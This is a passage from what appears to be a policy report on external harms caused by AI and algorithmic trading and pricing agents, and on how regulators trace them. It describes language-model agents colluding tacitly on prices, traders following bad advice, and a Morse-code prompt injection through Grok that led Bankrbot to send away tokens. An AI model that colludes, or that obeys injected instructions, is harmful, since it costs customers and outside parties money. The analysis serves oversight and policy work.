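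The cancellations could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A trader might have bought a share at 10 dollars during the crash and sold it at 38 dollars a few minutes later. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have sold a share they did not own and would have had to buy one at 40 dollars to deliver it, losing 2 dollars.

The crash also caused some real losses, meaning losses that were nobody else's gain. The SEC had teams of 20 or more people interviewing firms for much of the summer. A separate team spent three months combining share-trading data that each exchange kept in its own format, a problem that later record-keeping rules were meant to fix. Trades that would have benefited both sides did not happen because one side had withdrawn. These losses were probably small compared with the sums that changed hands.

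A lasting loss of confidence could have cost more. Schapiro noted that in every week between the crash and her speech four months later, investors took more money out of US equity mutual funds than they put in. If people keep their savings out of shares because they fear another crash, companies pay more to raise money, and some worthwhile projects never get built. But Schapiro acknowledged that investors also had other reasons to sell in the summer of 2010, and nobody has established how much of the selling the crash caused.

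The fund company bore some of the cost of its own effect on prices. It had sold about $1.9 billion of contracts by 2:45, so each 1% by which its selling lowered their average price cost it about $19 million. That gave it a reason to protect its own proceeds by selling more carefully next time, but no reason to consider the people whose stop-loss orders its sale may have set off, since their losses did not appear in its accounts.

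## Learning algorithms that raise other people's costs without an agreement

Pricing programs can keep prices high for years, whereas the selling program in the flash crash moved prices for less than an hour. The high prices cost customers money, and they can occur even when the programs' owners have asked them only to maximize profit. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without communicating.

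Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, and each uses a pricing program that can see the other shop's price. If the shops compete, each earns 100 dollars a day. If one owner controlled both, each shop would charge more and earn 160. Both now charge a fairly high price and earn 145 each. One program could undercut the other and earn 170 today. But if the other program responds tomorrow by cutting its own price, both earn 100 that day before prices recover. Undercutting gains 25 dollars and then loses 45, so a program that gives enough weight to future profit keeps its price where it is. The programs communicate only through prices that every customer can see.

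Researchers usually measure the result like this:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For the two shops, the gain is (145 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.75. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the shops earn as much as a monopoly would. Competitive profit here is what sellers earn when each picks its best price for a single round, given the other's price. Because the gain is a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, it gives little indication of the amount of money involved. If a monopoly could earn only 104 dollars a day, a gain of 0.75 would be worth 3 dollars a day.

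### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table. The rows are the combinations of prices the two sellers might have charged last period, the columns are the 15 prices it could charge next, and each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of future profit. After every period the program updates one cell:

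New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The programs began with no knowledge of the market and chose prices at random. Their random choices gradually became rarer, until they always picked the price with the highest estimate. The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions.

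The average profit gain was 0.85. If a unit costs 1 dollar to make, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47 dollars and the monopoly price is about 1.92 dollars. When both programs settled on the same price, the most common was 1.78 dollars. Under the paper's demand formula, 94 of every 100 potential customers would buy at the competitive price, but only 83 at 1.78 dollars. Those 83 each pay about 30 cents more, which is a transfer to the sellers. The other 11 go without the product, which is a real loss rather than a transfer.

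To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. Both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases.

| Version of the experiment | Average profit gain |
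|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Demand that varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Programs that give little weight to the future (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

Most markets have more than two sellers, and the gain falls as sellers are added. Part of the fall comes from slower learning, because with four sellers the table has over 750,000 cells. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to experiment, the gain rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. These results don't extend to a market with dozens of sellers, but many local markets, including those for petrol, have only two or three.

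Learning time is a more serious problem. At one typical setting the programs needed 850,000 periods on average, which is about 19 months if prices change every minute. Few firms would let a program charge random prices for that long. They could train it in a simulation first, but a program trained with one partner does not automatically cooperate with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell to about 0.20, then recovered to not quite its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the learning period after launch but not eliminate it.

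A program may also charge high prices by mistake, because it has never learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory held back output even more than programs with one. A program with no memory cannot punish a rival, so those results probably reflected poor learning. Calvano and colleagues' own programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory, which makes poor learning a less likely explanation for their high prices. In about half of the main sessions, each program had also learned its best possible response to the other, and the average shortfall across all sessions was only 0.2%.

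### Punishment and learning bias among AI traders

In financial markets, poor learning can be enough to produce the same result. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two Q-learning traders who know an asset's true value before everyone else. They profit by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. But their trades push the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit for both, so together they would earn more by trading less. The other participants are noise traders who place random orders, investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the traders' combined orders.

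When there was little noise, the traders learned to hold back and to punish each other. Their profit gain was about 0.75, similar to that in the pricing experiments. But their profit was only about 10% above the competitive level, compared with about 44% for Calvano and colleagues' sellers, because a monopoly has less to gain in this market. Dou and colleagues tested for punishment by adding an unexpected order that moved the price. After a very small movement, the traders did not change their behavior. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then held back again. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the traders received, the profit gain fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the traders were using the price to monitor each other.

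When there is a lot of noise, the price reveals little about what the other program did, so punishment cannot work. The programs still earned well above competitive profit because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program tries a large purchase and the noise traders happen to buy at the same moment. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of the profit from large purchases. It then rarely tries one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders had happened to sell, the program would have made a large profit and repeated the purchase, and further experience would have corrected its overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both programs end up trading too cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, the other did not react.

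Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion, nicknamed "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, so they would exclude the learning bias. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using it at all, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues rule one out in their abstract. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning, which is also close to the legal one. The disagreement over the word does not affect the size of the loss to others. Under both mechanisms, larger profit gains went with lower liquidity and prices further from the asset's true value.

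The mechanism affects how long the problem is likely to last. A firm whose program trades less because of the learning bias could earn more by trading more, so it would have a reason to replace the program if it noticed. It would have no such reason if the program were trading less to avoid punishment.

The simulated traders took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At a thousand periods a second, that would take from five and a half hours to 19 months. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them, and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

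### Language models and the wording of instructions

The objection about learning time largely doesn't apply to language models, because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used and ran it for only 300 periods. Each agent received its costs, up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not message each other, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating.

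The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. The instructions against undermining profitability led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly.

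The remark about selling more gave the agents no new information. Agents with the other instructions consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. A shop owner could easily write either version of the instructions without thinking about competitors.

Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' notes for an explanation of the higher prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such notes could be commentary that had no effect on the agents' decisions, like the PocketOS agent's "confession". To test this, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such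 a note can therefore raise prices, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original increase came from worries about price wars, which the agents wrote down fewer than six times per run on average.

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent. It mentions that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. None of the experiments measures how such tools have affected real prices.

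### Whether similar models trade alike

Agents can also move prices together without holding back or punishing anyone, by making the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. The study estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, removed that part, and compared what remained for every pair of models. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is fairly thin, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models and are not independent.

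Similar mistakes matter because they don't cancel out. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ is a little under a half. The average error of ten such traders has a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent traders. That is about the variance that 1.9 independent traders would have. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a lower figure from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

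The effect on prices depends on the information the agents share. Ross and colleagues built a market in which an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the value more closely when more language-model traders took part. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

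In this harsh test, the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience to bad advice. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so the results don't show whether a mix of models would have done better.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did test mixtures. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods, and their forecasts determined the price:

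Price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, which is what the asset is worth, but 98 if everyone forecasts 100. Agents were paid only when their forecast was within 7 of the price, so an agent that correctly valued the asset at 60 while the others forecast 100 would have earned nothing.

In markets made up of copies of a single model, some of the 15 models tested kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The same mixture of models could stay stable in one run and form repeated bubbles in another, even when only a minority of its agents came from bubble-forming models. Advanced models that valued the asset correctly among their own copies began to follow trends when others did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile. Using a variety of models may therefore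 reduce shared mistakes without making a market stable.

Nobody has yet shown this kind of harm from language-model traders in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes simultaneous selling by similar agents only as a plausible risk.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing programs comes from Germany, where petrol stations must disclose their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. A summary by two of the researchers, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), lists four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to oil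 prices, and how strongly it responded to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly in summer 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a station with rising profits might have more money for new technology. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would adopt it, since a brand's head office may help pay for it. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%.

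Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, though they should have if the software had simply been better at judging what customers would pay. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Of the explanations the researchers consider, punishment of price cuts fits this pattern best.

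A 40% rise in margins is much less than a 40% rise in price. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for 1.40 euros, drivers would pay about 3 cents more per litre. The estimate also changed between versions. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted, which is a slightly different group of markets.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and never saw the software itself. Some of the stations they counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for another reason, and a brand that helped to pay for software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. The researchers also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. If they did, the supplier's program may have used data from both stations, which is different from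 two separate programs adapting to each other. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms.

### A harm that appears in nobody's log

As with market impact, an inventory entry for this kind of harm requires someone to estimate a price that never existed. In the headphone example, a shop's log would list the profit of 145 dollars but not the 100 dollars the shop would have earned under competition. An investigator would have to estimate that second figure and could not use the log to check it. If the investigator estimated competitive profit at 130 dollars instead, the excess would fall from 45 dollars to 15 and the profit gain from 0.75 to 0.5.

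In the simulations, researchers could calculate the competitive level because they had written the formulas for cost and demand. Researchers studying Germany had to use other stations as the baseline. If a station without the software raised its price because its neighbours had become more expensive, the comparison would understate the harm.

The people involved also have little reason to look for the harm. A shop whose program has learned to keep prices high sees only better results. Its customers see that its competitor charges about the same, which looks like ordinary competition. Only someone with data on many sellers over a long period can see the harm.

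Dividing responsibility is also awkward. If margins rise only when two stations both adopt the software, each station's decision is a but-for cause of the entire increase. Yet each owner may have bought the software without knowing the other had it.

### What authorities monitor and what the law covers

Germany's price-disclosure system, run by a public office called the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, made the petrol study possible. Clark and Ershov point out that such systems also give pricing programs data to learn from and a perfect view of rivals' prices. They recommend that competition authorities carry out a census, because the published data do not identify which stations use software.

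Financial authorities worry more about similar behaviour than about high prices. In *Intelligent financial system*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) warn that uniform models could lead firms to move together, and that complex, opaque systems make it hard for regulators to spot manipulation in time. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, proposed indicators for tracking how widely financial firms use AI and how much they rely on the same suppliers. Relying on one supplier is a risk if that supplier fails. But if Ross and colleagues are right that models from different companies behave as similarly as models from the same one, counting suppliers will not reveal which firms are likely to trade alike. To find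 that out, a regulator would need to give the firms' agents the same scenarios and compare their orders.

Liability under competition law mostly depends on an agreement between firms. Firms that agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not violate most jurisdictions' competition statutes, even if prices rose as a result. Cases involving shared software are easier to bring because the supplier can act as a go-between. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 US lawsuits accusing the software company RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents. California's 2025 law on shared pricing algorithms also applies only when there is an agreement to restrain trade or pressure on others to adopt a recommended price, so it does not cover firms that independently run separate programs.

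US officials have signalled that they will not accept ignorance as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what counts as a serious compliance programme, and his remark does not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

Several economists would prefer the law to examine how programs set prices instead of whether firms communicated. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts obtain a suspect program and test it in a simulation of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing some programs before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts. Their argument assumes that the pricing rule is written in the program's code. A language model has no such rule to read, and changing a sentence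 in its instructions can change its prices. A test would therefore have to use the firm's exact wording and be repeated whenever the firm changed it. The result would also depend on which program the tested one was paired with. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs would have looked much more competitive to an examiner who had newly paired them with a program they had not trained with.

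## Trading rules that require a record of the algorithm behind each order

The researchers who studied German petrol stations had to infer which ones used pricing software. Financial regulators rarely have to infer who sent an order, because brokers and exchanges must record this. In some countries the records also identify the program that made the decision. Regulators wrote these rules for ordinary trading software, but they also cover orders from AI agents.

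### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent the market millions of orders by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that marker reached the eighth server, Power Peg started.

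Power Peg had originally stopped once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

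Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from because other systems also put positions there. Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

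Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but the limit did not stop orders automatically. The unwanted positions totaled more than 3,000 times that amount.

### What other traders gained and lost

Knight itself bore the $460 million loss, and its trades affected others through prices. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades and some got better ones, but it did not estimate the amounts.

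As in the flash crash, the losses were mostly transfers. Knight lost money by selling its unwanted shares at worse prices, and most of that money went to the people it traded with. Outsiders as a group therefore probably gained from the accident, although some lost.

The accident also shows that tracing an order to a firm is different from tracing it to a piece of software. Knight sent the orders, but for much of the 45 minutes its own staff did not know which part of their software was responsible. A code on each order naming the router would probably have shortened their search, but it would not have revealed that one server was running different code from the other seven.

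### The European codes for decision and execution

To compare the rules, suppose an agent built on a language model reads a false report that a small drug company has won approval for a medicine. The agent orders 500 of the company's shares at no more than 20 a share. The order slightly raises the price for the next buyer.

In the European Union, exchanges and other trading venues must record who was behind each order. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and a copy from its Financial Conduct Authority, FCA (2019), lists three of the parties: the member firm that submitted the order, the person or algorithm in that firm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), an investment decision algorithm determines what to buy or sell, and an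 execution algorithm then determines how to place the orders. In the flash crash, the fund company's managers chose to hedge and a program carried out the sale, so under these rules the investment decision field would have identified a person and the execution field a program.

The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* describes the order records that high-frequency firms keep. These records identify a person by a national identification number and an algorithm by a code of up to 50 letters and digits, which the firm chooses. Equiduct, a European trading venue, has its members put short codes on their orders and supply the full identifiers separately.

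If a trading firm runs the agent, the record of the imaginary order might contain "AGENT17" for the decision and "ROUTER3" for the execution. But the decision field covers only people and algorithms inside the firm. If a private customer runs the agent and it trades through a brokerage account, the broker leaves the field blank. The record then identifies the customer and the broker's router but does not show that a program chose the shares.

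Firms report completed transactions to the authorities by the end of the next working day. Firms and venues must also keep the order records for five years, but they only have to hand them over on request (European Commission, 2016). The public has no access to the reports or the records.

Synchronised clocks let investigators put orders from different firms in sequence. The EU's original standard, which it replaced in 2025, required high-frequency firms' clocks to stay within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. At Knight's average rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a clock one second off would have put about 1,500 trades out of sequence.

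Firms that trade by algorithm must also test that their systems work properly with the trading venue's systems and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Cancelling orders would have helped Knight stop trading, but it would not have reversed any of the 4 million completed trades.

### India's tags for private investors' programs

India's rules cover the private customers whom the European decision field leaves out. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* in February 2025. The rules require brokers to tag every algorithmic order with an identifier that the exchange provides. Customers' programs can connect to the broker only with a customer-specific key and from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved. The exchange must be able to shut off all orders carrying a particular algorithm's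 identifier.

Brokers and software suppliers asked for more time, so the start date moved from August to October 2025. SEBI (2025) then let unprepared brokers phase the rules in, and they have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

How much a tag reveals depends on how fast the program trades. According to the National Stock Exchange's (NSE) *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), the exchange treats every order that arrives through a customer's API connection as algorithmic. But a customer sending up to ten orders a second can use a standardised tag and need not register the program. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) prescribes a 13-digit code for the route an order took. For a customer's direct connection, the code is twelve 4s followed by 0, 2 or 4, so thousands of customers can send orders with the same code.

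The imaginary agent places one order, so it would get the standardised tag. An exchange employee could see that a program had sent the order through a customer's connection, and the broker could use the key and internet address to find the customer. But the tag is shared, so the exchange could not use it to shut off this agent alone and would have to ask the broker to block the customer. The agent would also have to set a price limit, as it did here, because the exchange does not allow algorithms to place market orders.

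A company that sold the same agent to investors would face stricter rules. SEBI calls an algorithm a black box if users don't know its logic and can't replicate it, which describes a language model well. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A language model's supplier can update the model without the provider changing any code, and the circular does not specify whether that counts as a change of logic.

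NSE also requires such providers to run their strategies on the broker's servers, though customers who write their own programs may run them at home. A provider whose agent sends each decision to a model in OpenAI's data centre would have difficulty meeting this requirement.

SEBI makes the broker the legal principal and the software provider its agent, so the broker has to handle investors' complaints. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, applied the same approach to AI in August 2026, when he said that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use (IANS, *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools*, 2026). Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reports that in November he promised detailed guidelines soon, including human oversight of critical decisions. The complaint procedure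 is for the broker's own customers. Another broker's customer who paid more because of an AI agent's order would not know they had anything to complain about.

### Checks before the trade and an audit trail after it in the United States

The US rules focus more on stopping bad orders than on identifying the programs behind them. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset credit or capital limit. These controls apply regardless of why a program sent an order, so a working limit at Knight could have stopped the router while staff were still looking for the fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

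The imaginary order would pass the broker's automated checks, which would confirm that the customer could afford 500 shares and that the price and size were not obviously wrong. These checks are good at catching a program that buys 397 million shares by mistake, but they cannot detect that a small purchase is based on a false report.

The order would then enter the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order in US shares and listed options from broker to exchange. It solves the problem of incompatible records that the SEC faced after the flash crash, but it does not cover futures, so it would not include the orders from the program that set off the crash. The required data include the customer, the broker, the time and the terms of the order, but not a code for the algorithm that made the decision, as Europe requires.

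The audit trail now contains less information about customers. In January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) changed its customer information system. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* reports that brokers no longer have to supply names, addresses, years of birth or tax numbers, and that the system's operator must delete those already collected. Investigators can still use a customer code to follow one customer's orders, but they have to ask a broker for the name. The change adds a step to attribution and makes the database less useful to thieves.

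On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed a larger change. It would take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that jointly run it, while collecting substantially the same data. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that Congress would fund the trail, that only authorised regulatory staff could use the data, and that some clock rules would apply to the exchanges for the first time. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. These accounts do not suggest that the SEC plans to add an algorithm code.

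### Where the record stops

The table follows the imaginary order when a private customer runs the agent and it trades slowly.

| Question | European Union | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customer? | Client identifier | Key and internet address, held by the broker | Customer code; the broker has the name |
| Did a program decide? | Field left blank | Yes, from the tag | No dedicated field |
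| Which program? | Field left blank | Standardised tag only | No dedicated field |
| Who can look? | Authorities, on request | Broker, exchange and regulator | Authorised regulatory staff |
| Which model, instructions and news report? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The last row matters most for finding the cause. To learn why the agent bought the shares, an investigator would need its instructions, the version of the model and the text of the false report as it stood that morning. The customer's harness might have stored all three, but these rules do not require a private customer to keep them, and the website may have corrected the report since.

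Even a firm's own identifier, such as "AGENT17", may refer to an algorithm whose behavior changes. The European rules call for a separate identifier for each set of computer code or trading strategy. With older programs, a new strategy usually meant new computer code. But a language-model agent can trade quite differently after someone edits a sentence in its instructions, as Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments demonstrated, and the firm might reasonably think it was still the same algorithm.

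None of the three systems has a field for the company that supplied the model. Suppose 1,000 customers of different brokers use agents built on the same model, and all the agents buy after reading the false report. In Europe and the United States, the records would list 1,000 customers with no evident connection. The Indian records would be more useful if the customers had all bought the same registered product, because its identifier would be on every order, but not if they had built their own agents. A regulator worried about similar models trading alike would therefore learn little from the existing fields, though adding the model's name and version would be a fairly small change.

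The records make it possible to list every trade that followed the agent's order, which is far more information than anyone has for a wiki or a mailbox. But they do not measure the order's effect on others, so investigators would still have to estimate its market impact.

### Payments on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger of transfers that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Its accounts are addresses, long strings of characters that anybody can create without giving a name. Outsiders can see much more about transactions than they can on a stock exchange, but much less about the people making them.

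In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a token named after it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet on the Solana blockchain and the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, Solana's currency (about $320), to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), citing Pash, reports that the agent sent roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by Pash's estimate.

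The public record of the transfer doesn't show why the agent made it. ChainCatcher describes two explanations. One is that the agent made a decimal error, sending 52,439,283 tokens when it meant to send 52,439. The other is Pash's account that a tool error forced a restart, after which the agent recovered its personality from its logs but not the state of its wallet. Pash's account seems more likely, because it would be quite a coincidence for a slip of three decimal places to produce exactly the number of tokens the agent owned. Pash also had the agent's logs, though as its creator Pash was not a neutral witness.

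The size of the loss is uncertain too. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, valued the tokens at roughly $250,000, a little over half of Pash's figure. Neither figure includes the effect that selling so many tokens would have on the price. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000 and that the token later rose by about 32%.

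Pash, the operator, bore the loss, and the recipient, an outsider, gained, so most of this effect was not an external harm. Other holders of the token may have lost from the recipient's sale, but the later rise in price makes that hard to establish.

Outsiders knew whom to ask because Pash had announced the agent on X. If the person running it had been anonymous, outsiders would have had only an address. People can also hide by using many addresses. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026), a study of Solana scams, found that some fraudsters spread their tokens this way to avoid monitoring. It puts the average transaction fee at $0.00025, or about 4,000 transfers per dollar.

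Knowing which wallet made a payment also does not always reveal who caused it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an attacker who got Grok, a chatbot, to decode a Morse code message and pass the instruction hidden in it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000. The ledger would show a payment from one address to another, but not the Morse code message that led to it.

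The paper's remedy resembles the US market access rule. An agent's operator registers a maximum payment or a list of permitted recipients in advance, and a program compares each recorded payment with it. A cap of $500 would have flagged both payments as breaches, regardless of what the agent had misunderstood or who had deceived it. But the program checks payments after they are made, so it cannot stop the money from leaving, as a broker's check can.

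Some token issuers can undo blockchain payments, although people often describe these payments as irreversible. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a theft after which the issuer destroyed about $2.4 million of its tokens in the attacker's wallet and created replacements for the victim. In another case, a freeze on an attacker's address blocked direct transfers, but the attacker had approved transfers from a second address, and 78.5% of the funds were lost.

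## Tracing an action to the agent's owner and to its cause

Wikis and public databases have no equivalent of the codes on stock-market orders, so their owners need other ways to trace an agent. Finding out which action caused the damage is a separate problem.

### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that would reveal more about who uses agents and how. It recommends further study of all three rather than immediate adoption.

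An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a web request or a watermark on an image. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may identify the particular agent and link to details such as its user, its tools and its model's test results. The identifier's designers also have to decide who can read it. A bank may need to know whose agent is making a payment, while the recipient of an email may need to know only that an agent wrote it.

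Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can stop those that break a rule. It doesn't require storing data, but it catches only problems that a program can recognise at that moment, such as a payment above a limit. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. They can help with an effect that nobody noticed at the time, if someone has kept them long enough.

An identifier could have told the DseWiki moderator whose agents were posting, with no need for outsiders to work it out from public traces.

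Parts of the 2024 proposal now exist. Since 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests with the HTTP Message Signatures standard, so a website can verify that a request came from the agent. The signature identifies the vendor but not the customer who set the task. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

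### Planting a code for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to an account even if the agent carries no identifier. Much of what an agent reads is sent to the vendor's model, and the vendor logs it under an account. If an outsider can get the agent to read a distinctive piece of text, the vendor can search its logs for that text and find the account.

The affected party reports the problem to an authority, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team. The authority places a "canary" where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code (RMA-7T4Q19, for example) in a reply to one of the agent's messages. The authority notes when the agent reads it, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. Each vendor searches its model inputs from that window for the code, and a vendor that finds it can identify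 the account. That vendor can then warn the customer, suspend the account or give the details to investigators through a legal process.

If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to predict where it will go next. That would have been easy on DseWiki, where the agents kept returning to the same pages. But a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed these agents, because OpenAI was running them itself.

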